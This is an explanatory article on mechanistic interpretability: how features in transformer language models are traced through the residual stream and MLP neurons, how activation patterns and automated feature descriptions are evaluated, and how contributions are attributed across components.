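# How transformer features are traced to the residual stream and MLP neurons

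## The residual stream, MLP neurons and features

A language model takes a text divided into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of similar layers. People design the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, and nobody specifies what those weights compute. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the field's modern form to work on image models that culminated around 2020. Researchers soon applied the approach to language models.

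Much of this work concerns features, which are properties of the text that the model represents internally, such as "this is a surname" or "the subject of this sentence is singular". Tracing a feature means working out which parts of the model produced it on a given piece of text. This is tractable because the parts of a transformer pass information to each other by adding vectors to a running total, which a researcher can separate back into those vectors.

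### One token through a transformer

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on unfinished sentences such as "The secretary near the cars". The next word should be "has", to agree with "secretary", but the last word, "cars", is plural, so the model cannot get the verb right from that word alone.

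The model starts by looking up an embedding for each token: a learned vector with a few hundred entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector at "cars" then goes through the layers one after another. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron", a small network in its own right), and each part computes a new vector and adds it to the old one. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, a layer does this to the vector x at position t:

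x′ = x + Σₕ attnₕ(x₁, …, xₜ)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The sum over h runs over the layer's attention heads, which work in parallel. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If the model works correctly, " has" gets a higher score than " have".

The running vector is the residual stream. Write e for the embedding, a for what a layer's attention adds and m for what its MLP adds, and the stream after layer k is

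xₖ = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₖ + mₖ

with one such sum at every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

Only attention moves information between positions. A head at "cars" assigns a weight to each position up to and including its own, applies a fixed linear map to the vectors there, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at "cars". The embedding, the MLPs and the unembedding treat each position separately. So if the stream at "cars" carries the fact that the subject is singular, some head must have moved that fact, or information used to compute it, from an earlier position. A transformer with no layers can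 predict the next token only from the current one, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". Elhage and colleagues point out that this direct path from embedding to logits remains as one term of the sum in every larger transformer.

Before each attention or MLP layer reads the residual stream, the model normalizes the vector, mostly by dividing it by its overall size. Researchers can fold the rest of the normalization into the neighbouring weights, but not this division, because the divisor depends on the text. The pieces of the sum still add up to the normalized vector, but their common scale changes from token to token.

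### What an MLP neuron does

Inside an MLP sit the neurons, typically about four times as many per layer as the stream has dimensions. In the simplest design each neuron has a read direction r, a threshold-like constant b, a nonlinear function σ and a write direction w. It computes

pre-activation = r · x + b

activation = σ(pre-activation)

and adds activation × w to the stream. The dot product r · x measures how far the stream points along the read direction. A common choice for σ in simple models is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so that the neuron adds nothing when its pre-activation falls below zero. The output of the MLP is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons, plus a constant in some models. Many current models, Llama among them, use a gated variant in which two read directions jointly set the activation, but each neuron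 still has a single write direction.

A neuron can therefore add only one vector to the stream, in varying amounts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare the neuron to a steering vector (a vector that researchers add to the stream by hand to shift a model's behaviour) that the context switches on. The pre-activation is linear in the stream, and the stream is a sum, so the pre-activation splits into one contribution from the embedding and one from each earlier component. The output of σ does not split this way, so the amount of w the neuron adds depends on all the contributions together.

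Some neurons have write directions nearly opposite to their read directions. Elhage and colleagues took this as a hint that these neurons clean up the stream by detecting something in it and subtracting it to free space. This matters for tracing because a component can contribute to a feature's value by removing something from the stream.

### Which coordinates mean something

The residual stream is a list of numbers, as the neuron activations are, but there is no good reason to interpret the stream one entry at a time. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would give the same model with entirely different coordinates, leaving aside small details of some normalization schemes. For example, suppose the stream had two coordinates, with the value (3, 1), and a neuron had the read direction (1, 1). Their dot product is 4. If both are rotated by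 ninety degrees, the stream becomes (−1, 3) and the read direction becomes (−1, 1), and the dot product is still 4.

Neuron activations can't be rotated this way without changing the model's behaviour, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns the pre-activations (−2, 3) into (0, 3). If the pair is first rotated to (−3, −2), ReLU gives (0, 0), and rotating back can't recover the 3. Because the choice of axes matters, researchers say that neuron activations have a privileged basis and the residual stream does not. A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a single neuron represents, though the question may not have a simple answer.

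In practice, the stream's axes are not quite as interchangeable as the argument implies. Large transformers often have a few stream coordinates with enormous values. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found 20 to 60 such outliers among the 1,280 coordinates of a typical layer in a model with 200 million parameters. When they rotated the matrices of a trained model that used rotation-invariant normalization, its performance barely changed, so the model did not depend on those particular axes. When they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers, the outliers disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates the layers used for computation. They tentatively attribute the outliers to the training algorithm, Adam, which rescales the update to each weight individually, so its updates depend on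 the choice of axes.

Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that could carry subject-verb agreement in Llama. They needed about a hundred times fewer units when they used the neurons' activations than when they used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which lie along the residual stream's arbitrary axes. Earlier comparisons had used the output coordinates and called them neurons, which made neurons look worse than they are.

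### Features as directions

If single coordinates of the stream mean little, the usual proposal is that a feature is a direction. On this view, the stream at "cars" might contain 2 times a "singular subject" direction, plus half of an "inside a prepositional phrase" direction, plus many other directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a representation linear. The features may be complicated functions of the text, but the vector is a sum of their directions, weighted by the features' values. Old results on word embeddings support the idea, such as the finding that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". It remains a hypothesis about how models mostly work, and the same researchers admitted that they had no fully satisfactory definition of a feature.

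A single neuron can also be a feature's direction if it responds to only one property. Early interpretability work on image models found many such neurons, but work on language models found fewer. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

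The leading explanation was superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The smallest case has two non-negative features, f and g, stored in one dimension as h = f − g. When g is zero, ReLU(h) returns f exactly, and when f is zero, ReLU(−h) returns g. These readouts are wrong only when both features are present, an error called interference. If each feature is present one time in a hundred, independently of the other, both are present one time in ten thousand. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) state more generally for this case that, as the features get rarer, the unexplained share of their variance goes to zero with a ReLU readout, while a purely linear readout can never explain more than half.

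Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that small networks learn this kind of trick on their own. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it stored more of them, in directions that were not all perpendicular. The researchers said it was very unclear how far this result applies to real language models.

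Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem. Shi and colleagues note that orthogonal features also yield polysemantic neurons if their directions don't line up with the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a model has a single on-off neuron and must handle four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model's average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the neuron that fires in two situations, even though the model has no superposition.

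### Learned dictionaries

Neurons looked like poor units of analysis, and after 2022 much of the field began learning better ones. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists three observations behind the move: polysemanticity, representations that seemed to change from layer to layer, and some computations, such as recalling a fact, that seemed to involve many neurons at once.

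The main tool was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where c is a constant vector, the d's are learned directions and the f's say how strongly each one is present. The SAE computes each f much as a simple neuron computes its activation, with a read direction and a ReLU. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the total size of the f's, so that on any one token most of them are zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer model with 512 neurons and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. They found most of these much easier to interpret than the neurons. By mid-2024 researchers were extracting SAE features from models with billions of parameters.

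SAEs can make tracing difficult because a typical SAE feature is a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Following one feature through an MLP to the next can mean accounting for all of them. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP's computation with a wide network that takes the MLP's input and learns to reproduce its output with only a few active units. Dunefsky and colleagues developed transcoders for this purpose, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built on them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to map the steps of a computation across a whole model.

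"Feature", which already meant a direction in the residual stream, thus came to also mean one unit of a learned dictionary, with its own activation, read direction and write direction. (Some papers call these units latents.) In the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues examined a transcoder feature by taking the dot product of its read direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and they concluded that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames. In the dictionary sense, the feature is this transcoder unit, while in the older sense it is whatever direction in the stream carries the surname property to later layers. The unit's write direction may match that direction well or badly. The label "Polish surnames" is also an interpretation, since "oglu" is a Turkish ending and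 "chenko" a Ukrainian one.

The two senses can refer to different things because a dictionary is trained separately from the model and may contain units that correspond to nothing in it. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several of the usual quality measures, so those scores should be treated with caution. Neurons, by contrast, are part of the model itself, and by late 2026 they had prominent defenders again, including Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also gave evidence that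 some transcoder features closely match single neurons.

### What a trace has to explain

Suppose the surname direction is strongly present in the stream at some token in the middle of a model. An explanation of where it came from has to answer three questions:

1. Was the feature already in the stream before the layer in question, perhaps from the embedding itself?
2. Which attention heads and MLP neurons wrote it, and how much did each add?
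3. What made those components active on this text?

Answering the last question requires returning to the first two, because a neuron becomes active in response to what its read direction picks up from the stream, which earlier components also put there. An attribution is a number that measures how much one component contributed to another's value. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, its average, or its value on some other text, so researchers can see what changes in the rest of the model.

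## What token-level activation patterns show about a feature

The simplest evidence about a feature is a record of when it is active. For an MLP neuron or a transcoder unit, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text and stores the activation at every token. For a direction in the residual stream, the researcher stores the dot product of the stream with that direction instead. Because this method doesn't examine the model's weights, it shows which texts activate the feature but not how the model computes the activation from the text.

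### Recording a feature over a corpus

In a typical set-up, Shabalin and Piotrowski ran each model in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* over 10 million tokens of text, in 128-token sequences, and cached the activations. To examine a feature, they took excerpts of up to 40 tokens around the token where it peaked. They treated each gated neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative, because the two signs usually occur on different inputs. Most activations of the neuron they plotted were close to zero, and a few were very large in either direction.

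One example is a neuron in layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Its activation was 23.0 at "apologies" in "So first, my apologies for taking a month", 17.1 at "apology" in another text, and 13.1 at "apologize" in a third. The natural description is "forms of the word *apology*". The neuron's write direction fits this description because it raises the scores of "apologize", "apology" and similar tokens.

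A neuron may be active at a token because of what is likely to come next, since the model is predicting the next token. The text after a token can therefore help explain the activation there, even though attention can't look ahead. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and also seemed to have several unrelated functions. Many of the odd cases came just before the word "boat". The tool that had labelled them unrelated used only the preceding text.

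### Top examples and the rest of the range

Most descriptions of a feature start from the passages with the highest activations. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system that uses several language models together to describe a neuron, characterizes each neuron by a "high-activation dataset" of such passages. These passages are easy to read and often have an obvious theme, but they are a tiny part of the record. The ten highest activations in 10 million tokens, for example, cover one token in a million.

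The usual remedy is to sample from the feature's whole range of activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski sorted a feature's excerpts by peak activation, split them into ten equal groups and drew one excerpt from each. Such samples often suggest a broader feature than the top examples do. According to Cammarata, the weaker activations of a neuron for Donald Trump include MAGA hats and people around Trump, and those of the Titanic neuron include other voyages and steam engines. The number of things a neuron seems to respond to therefore depends partly on how weak an activation the researcher counts.

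Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much this matters with a sorting test. They showed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, ten excerpts that activated one feature and ten that activated another. They then asked it which of the two features one more excerpt belonged to, so guessing would be right half the time. They ran 500 trials for each condition, on neurons and on transcoder features from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. With excerpts from the top of the activation range, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. With excerpts from the whole range, neurons did noticeably worse.

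The test is fairly lenient, because two features picked at random usually have little in common. A judge with only a vague idea of each could tell a neuron for apologies from one for chemistry. But neurons and transcoder features both had this advantage, so the gap between them across the full range of activations is probably real. The gap matters less if the model makes little use of neurons' weak activations, and Tigges and colleagues report that most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme values. The case for transcoder features is stronger when the goal is to explain every activation than when it is to explain the strong ones.

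### Texts chosen to test a hypothesis

A corpus contains whatever people happened to write, so a researcher who already has a hypothesis about a feature can often test it more efficiently by choosing the texts.

When the hypothesis involves a quantity, researchers can vary that quantity and plot the activation against it, which gives a tuning curve, a term from neuroscience. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found features that peak at particular character positions within a line and together help the model predict where the line will break. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar features in Gemma 3 4B and found eight transcoder features at layer 20 with clean peaks. Seven of them followed the tuning curve of a single neuron. For arithmetic, they varied both numbers in an addition problem and plotted the activations as a grid. A tuning curve is more informative than a set of top examples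 because it includes the values at which the feature is weakly active or inactive.

For other hypotheses, the best texts are near misses, which have almost everything the hypothesis requires. Suppose a feature seems to respond to the phrase "social security". Random passages without the phrase are a poor test, because a feature that responded to "security" alone would pass almost as well. Passages with "national security" or "social media" are much better tests. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* supports using near misses to test automatically written descriptions, which tend to be too broad. It reports that searching for sentences that are similar to the activating ones but do not activate the feature falsifies these descriptions more effectively.

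Shabalin and Piotrowski built a large near-miss test of this kind, following a method from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). The method trains a probe, a linear classifier limited to a small number of units, to predict whether a text has some property. On a standard suite of 113 such tasks, neurons had matched or beaten transcoder features in all eight models tested. The tasks on which transcoders did better consistently involved detecting a bigram, a pair of adjacent words. So the researchers took 1,500 bigrams whose words occur together far more often than their separate frequencies would predict. For each, they collected 1,600 texts with the bigram, 800 with only the first word, and 800 with only the second.

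A probe's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen text with the bigram a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The reported mean for neurons was 0.988, but that figure doesn't describe single neurons. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron averaged between 0.85 and 0.89 depending on the layer, and it took eight neurons to reach 0.98 or 0.99. A single transcoder feature averaged between 0.96 and 0.99.

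The researchers then took the best single unit for each bigram and found the passage in a web corpus where that unit was most active. The passage contained the bigram 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and 0.0% of the time for neurons.

These results can both be true because the probe measures how a neuron's activation varies among texts that the researcher selected, while the top contexts show which texts in the whole corpus activate it most. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 3 on "social security", 1 on "national security" and "social media", and 20 on passages about seat belts. Its AUC on the bigram test is 1, since 3 is always greater than 1, but its top contexts are all about seat belts. A high probe score means that the information is available in the neuron's activation, not that the neuron is a "social security" neuron.

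Results for other models suggest caution about the transcoders too. In Qwen 3 4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the top passage contained the bigram for 21.7% of one transcoder's features but 2.6% of another's, although the two had similar AUCs. The researchers trained the two differently, so a good match partly reflects the training method. For neurons in the larger Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the figure was 20.1%. That model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small MLPs and runs only a few of them on each token, so it has many more neurons that can specialize.

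### Turning a pattern into a description, and scoring it

A large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and a dictionary can have millions of features, so researchers now use language models to write most descriptions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source pipeline for this. A language model receives passages with the feature's activations and writes a short explanation. A second step tests whether the explanation predicts the feature's activations.

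There are three main kinds of test:

- **Detection.** A judge model reads the description and a passage, and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage.
- **Simulation.** A model reads the description and predicts the activation at each token. Researchers compare the predictions with the real activations, usually by their correlation.
- **Input synthesis.** A model reads the description and writes new text that should activate the feature strongly. Researchers then run the text through the original model and measure the activation.

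Simulation requires a number at each token, but a description that is too broad can still get a high correlation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a simulator that marks the word "stop" in every context and still gets a high correlation, even though the feature is active in only some of them. Detection is easier for the judge and takes less compute, so researchers can score a description on many more passages, and more varied ones. How demanding detection is depends on the passages they use as negatives.

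Scores have risen a lot since the first attempts. Cammarata, who started the 2023 OpenAI project that introduced simulation scoring, recalls that it found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, published the same year, a human rater gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Those projects used weaker describers and studied older, smaller models, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from differences in the neurons themselves.

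More recent systems revise their descriptions. *NeuronScope* feeds a neuron's actual activations back to the describer, which splits or corrects its explanation. On three open-weight models, this gave higher correlations than describing each neuron in a single pass. Some improvement was to be expected, since activations both guided the revisions and determined the score.

The forum post *automating interpretability with agents* describes an agent built after EleutherAI's automated pipeline sometimes produced descriptions that were wrong, or correct but unreadable. The agent could test hypotheses, steer the model and refine its answer. Its descriptions scored only as well as the pipeline's, and human experts with a full set of tools scored worse than both. Perhaps the experts understood the features less well, or perhaps the scores reward descriptions that predict activations and give little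 credit for the kind of understanding an expert adds.

### The description tests on Qwen3.6

The strongest published results for neurons come from Tigges and colleagues, who studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. They had research agents run experiments on individual neurons and write plain-language descriptions, then evaluated the descriptions in all three ways.

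In the detection test, a judge given the description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the comparison passages were random text. This is good evidence that the descriptions are informative, but random text is an easy baseline because most of it has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. If a neuron responds to apologies from companies, the description "apologies" will separate its passages from random ones almost perfectly, and "customer service" might too. Only near misses, such as apologies between friends, would show that both descriptions are too broad.

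When a feature is rare, even a judge with 95% accuracy can also be wrong about most of the passages it flags. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. In 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires. It would also flag 4,995 of the other 99,900, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. A description good enough to recognize a neuron's examples may therefore be much too loose to find them in a corpus.

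Tigges and colleagues measured how simulated activations affect the model, not just how well they correlate with real ones. The simulated activations, predicted from a neuron's description alone, reversed 73% of the reversible damage that ablating the neuron does to the model's predictions. This measure has the advantage of weighting each error by how much it affects the model's predictions. The result applies to the neurons' high-activation regimes, so it doesn't show how well the descriptions predict weak activations.

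Even an imprecise simulation can improve on the baseline, which is an ablated neuron. Suppose a neuron's activations at four tokens are 8, 10, 12 and 10, and the damage grows with the square of the error. Setting all four to zero gives a total squared error of 408. A simulator that predicts 10 every time has an error of only 8, so it undoes 98% of the damage without predicting any of the variation. Real neurons are less regular, and the damage may not grow with the square of the error. Still, a useful control would be to insert the neuron's average strong activation wherever the passage is on topic. A simulation's improvement over that control would measure how much the description adds about particular tokens.

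In the synthesis test, a model used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because the text is new, and a vague or mistaken description would be unlikely to produce such an extreme value. However, the model can pack a passage with triggers in a way that ordinary writers wouldn't. The test also shows only that a description includes something sufficient to activate the neuron, and the description may miss other things that activate it. For example, if a neuron responds strongly to both apologies and seat belts, a description that mentions only apologies can still produce a record activation.

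The tests partly complement each other. A description can score worse on detection if it misses one of the neuron's triggers and the test passages include that trigger, and it can score worse on synthesis if it is too vague to act on. But none of the three baselines is designed specifically to catch descriptions that are slightly too broad.

### When the choice of texts determines the pattern

All of these scores also depend on the corpus. The classic demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which examined unit 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The paper compared the sentences that activated this unit most in three corpora. In questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs, such as "What's the meaning of Johnny Cash's song". In Wikipedia passages, they described historical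 events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

The researchers then checked whether this was typical. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets taken from a unit's top activations, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets, and when the researchers used random directions instead of units, the annotators found patterns 82% of the time.

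Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the geometry of BERT's representations. BERT places similar sentences close together, and sentences from each dataset occupy their own region. Within one region, the sentences furthest along any direction are often close to each other, so they tend to have something in common. A reader therefore sees a consistent theme even if the direction has no meaning of its own. In another dataset, the sentences furthest along the same direction are in a different region and have a different theme.

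Some of the patterns carried over between datasets. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation increased. This was true of 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs within a single dataset, and of 7.4% in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. The researchers therefore distinguished global concepts, which have the same direction everywhere, from concepts that have a direction only within one dataset.

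The "neurons" in this experiment were coordinates of the residual stream after BERT's last layer, so it isn't surprising that they looked no more meaningful than random directions. The result provides little evidence about whether MLP neurons are interpretable, though it is often counted against neurons, and Shone and Dunlap list it among the reasons researchers moved away from them. The experiment also shows why a pattern found in only one corpus may be a fact about that corpus, whatever unit is being studied.

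Later researchers have tried to guard against this by using more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next token, using The Pile, a corpus made up of many smaller datasets. The researchers found that each neuron's top prompts came from at least two of those datasets. They acknowledged that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came from only one kind of text.

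Even a corpus of 10 billion tokens leaves out some kinds of text. After the Qwen3.6 results appeared, the pseudonymous forum author testingthewaters (2026) asked in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts they were based on. The post lists several kinds that would make a harder test, including gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and puzzles whose rules the model must learn from the prompt. Researchers study a model's internals largely to anticipate its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a description that holds only on ordinary web text would be of limited help.

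More studies should use random directions as a control. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses, because they deliberately did not correct for the number of comparisons. Picking the ten strongest activations out of millions carries a similar risk. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. For a feature's description, a reasonable minimum is to check that the same procedure does worse on random directions or on an untrained model.

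### One pattern, two mechanisms

A description that passes all these tests, on varied text and with near misses, predicts when the feature is active but not what the feature does to the model's output. For example, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the model's prediction in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the neuron's activations doesn't mention John.

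A token-level activation pattern also doesn't show how the model computed the activation. For example, a unit might be active only when two properties of the text, A and B, are both present. One earlier component contributes 0.9 to the unit's input when A is present, and another contributes 0.8 when B is present. At least two simple mechanisms could produce this pattern. An additive unit sums its inputs, subtracts a threshold of 1.0 and outputs whatever is left above zero. A multiplicative gate outputs the product of the two inputs.

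| Inputs | Additive unit | Multiplicative gate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A alone (0.9) | 0 | 0 |
| B alone (0.8) | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| A doubled (1.8), B absent | 0.8 | 0 |

The two units behave almost identically on the first four rows. They would have the same top examples and respond the same way to near misses that lack A or B, so one description would fit both. They differ only on the last row, where A is 1.8. That value alone takes the additive unit past its threshold, while the gate still outputs zero because it multiplies by zero.

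There may be no text that fits the last row, which requires a stronger A. If A is the property "the previous word is *social*", it is either true or false, so no text can strengthen it. If A is a property like "this passage sounds angry", stronger examples probably exist, and a researcher can look for them. If there are none, the researcher has to intervene in the model to increase A's contribution directly, which goes beyond observing activations on text.

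An earlier neuron may also have already combined A and B and written the result to the residual stream, in which case the unit uses neither mechanism and only copies the result. Its activations could again be the same, but the feature would have come from the earlier neuron. The line-position features in Gemma 3 4B include a milder real case. One transcoder feature had a tuning curve much like a neuron's, though somewhat sharper, but its weights did not line up with the neuron's. The similar curves therefore did not show that the two units read and wrote the same directions.

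Activation patterns are good for refuting hypotheses about a feature. If a unit fires strongly on a passage without B, the claim that it requires both properties is wrong, and so is the simple gate. If it doesn't fire on a passage with both, A and B are not sufficient. That would rule out both units in the table as complete explanations, although A and B could still be part of a mechanism in which something else in the passage lowers the pre-activation. A hypothesis that survives many such tests is a good summary of when the feature is active. But the corpus can't distinguish between mechanisms that predict the same activations on every text in it. To choose between them, a researcher has to find out which components supplied the 0.9 and the 0.8, and how the unit combined them.

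## Splitting a feature's value into contributions from earlier components

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher who has recorded those outputs can use simple dot products to calculate how much each one contributed to a feature on a given token. Interpreting the results is harder, because a large contribution can have little to do with the text, and its size may not predict the effect of removing it.

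### What the stream carried and what the MLP wrote

Take a feature that is a direction v in the residual stream. Its value at a token is the dot product of v with the stream there. An MLP layer turns the stream x′ into x″ by adding each neuron's activation times its write direction w, plus a constant bias vector. Taking the dot product of everything with v gives

v · x″ = v · x′ + Σᵢ activationᵢ × (v · wᵢ) + v · bias

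The first term, v · x′, comes from the residual stream entering the layer, and the rest comes from the MLP. A neuron contributes a lot only if it is strongly active and its write direction has a large component along v. If that component is negative, an active neuron lowers the feature's value.

The carried part is a sum too. With e for the token's embedding, it expands to

v · x′ = v · e + Σₕ v · (output of head h) + Σⱼ activationⱼ × (v · wⱼ) + v · (earlier biases)

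Here h runs over all attention heads up to and including this layer's, and j runs over the neurons of all earlier layers. "Carried forward" is relative to a layer, so an MLP three layers back may have written the feature. All the terms belong to the same token position.

The identity also splits up a later neuron's pre-activation if v is replaced with that neuron's read direction. The same works for a transcoder feature, and the dot products between write and read directions are then fixed connection weights between features. In the Pythia models, as Dunefsky and colleagues note, attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input. The sum is unchanged, but a layer's heads can't influence that layer's neurons.

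Normalization complicates this because a neuron reads a rescaled copy of the stream. In RMSNorm, which Llama uses, the copy is

x̂ = γ ⊙ x / S

where γ is a learned vector that rescales each coordinate and S is the square root of the average squared entry of x. Every component affects S, so v · x̂ does not split into separate contributions. The usual remedy is to record S on the token in question and treat it as a constant. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) expresses this as a change of direction: v · x̂ equals the dot product of x itself with (γ ⊙ v)/S. With that direction in place of v, the identity holds again. LayerNorm, the older scheme in GPT-2, also subtracts the average entry, but that step is linear and causes no trouble. Holding the divisor fixed doesn't change the number the model computes, as *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic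 Interpretability* (2024) points out. It only makes the number divisible into parts.

Some models, such as Gemma 2, also normalize each MLP's output before adding it to the stream. The contributions have to include that rescaling, or they won't add up to the feature's value.

### A worked example

Suppose a feature turns on when its value exceeds 1.0 and, for simplicity, the normalization divisor is 1 and the biases are 0. Before an MLP layer, the embedding has contributed 0.4 and an attention head 1.1. In the layer, neuron A has an activation of 2.0 and its write direction has a dot product of 0.9 with v, so it contributes 1.8. Neuron B has an activation of 1.5 and a dot product of −0.4, so it contributes −0.6. The total is 2.7, so the feature is on.

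| Component | Contribution | Total without it | Feature without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.4 | 2.3 | on |
| Attention head | 1.1 | 1.6 | on |
| Neuron A | 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.9 | off |
| Neuron B | 1.5 × (−0.4) = −0.6 | 3.3 | on |

The residual stream contributed 1.5 to the feature's value before the MLP, and the MLP added 1.2. Neuron A made the largest contribution, and it is the only component whose removal turns the feature off. But the feature was already above its threshold before the MLP, so removing the whole MLP would leave it on at 1.5, and A is necessary only while B subtracts 0.6.

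In the table, "without A" means that A's activation is zero. Suppose instead that A's activation averages 1.8 over a large corpus, and a researcher replaces the 2.0 with that average. This removes only 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which leaves the feature on at 2.52. In general, a neuron's contribution relative to a baseline activation a₀ is

(activation − a₀) × (v · w)

Both answers are correct. A supplied two-thirds of the feature's value relative to zero, but very little relative to its own average, because A is almost as active on other texts. A is therefore a poor explanation of why the feature is on here and off elsewhere.

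An attribution means little unless its baseline is stated. A contribution measured relative to zero depends partly on how the model is written down. One could subtract 1.8 from A's activation everywhere and add 1.8 times its write direction to the layer's bias. The model's outputs would be exactly the same, but A's contribution relative to zero would now be 0.18, and the bias would get the other 1.62. If the baseline is the average activation, the contribution depends on the corpus, and a neuron that is usually inactive and occasionally very active may almost never take its average value. A researcher can also ask a more specific question by using the activation on one chosen contrasting text as the baseline.

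The table also leaves out indirect effects. Suppose the head's output helps activate neuron A, and A's activation would drop from 2.0 to 0.5 without it. Removing the head would then lower the total by 1.1 directly and by another 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 through A. The total would fall to 0.25 and the feature would turn off, whereas subtracting only the direct contribution would leave it on at 1.6. Finding such effects requires rerunning the model with the head ablated, or repeating the attribution for neuron A.

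### What a fixed divisor hides

The divisor depends on the size of the whole stream, so removing neuron A from a real model would change the divisor. If it fell from 1 to 0.85, the remaining 0.9 would become 0.9 / 0.85 = 1.06, and the feature would stay on after all.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived a formula for this when a researcher ablates an attention head and measures a logit. The same algebra applies to any direction:

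change in value = (S/S′ − 1) × old value + (S/S′) × change in the component's contribution

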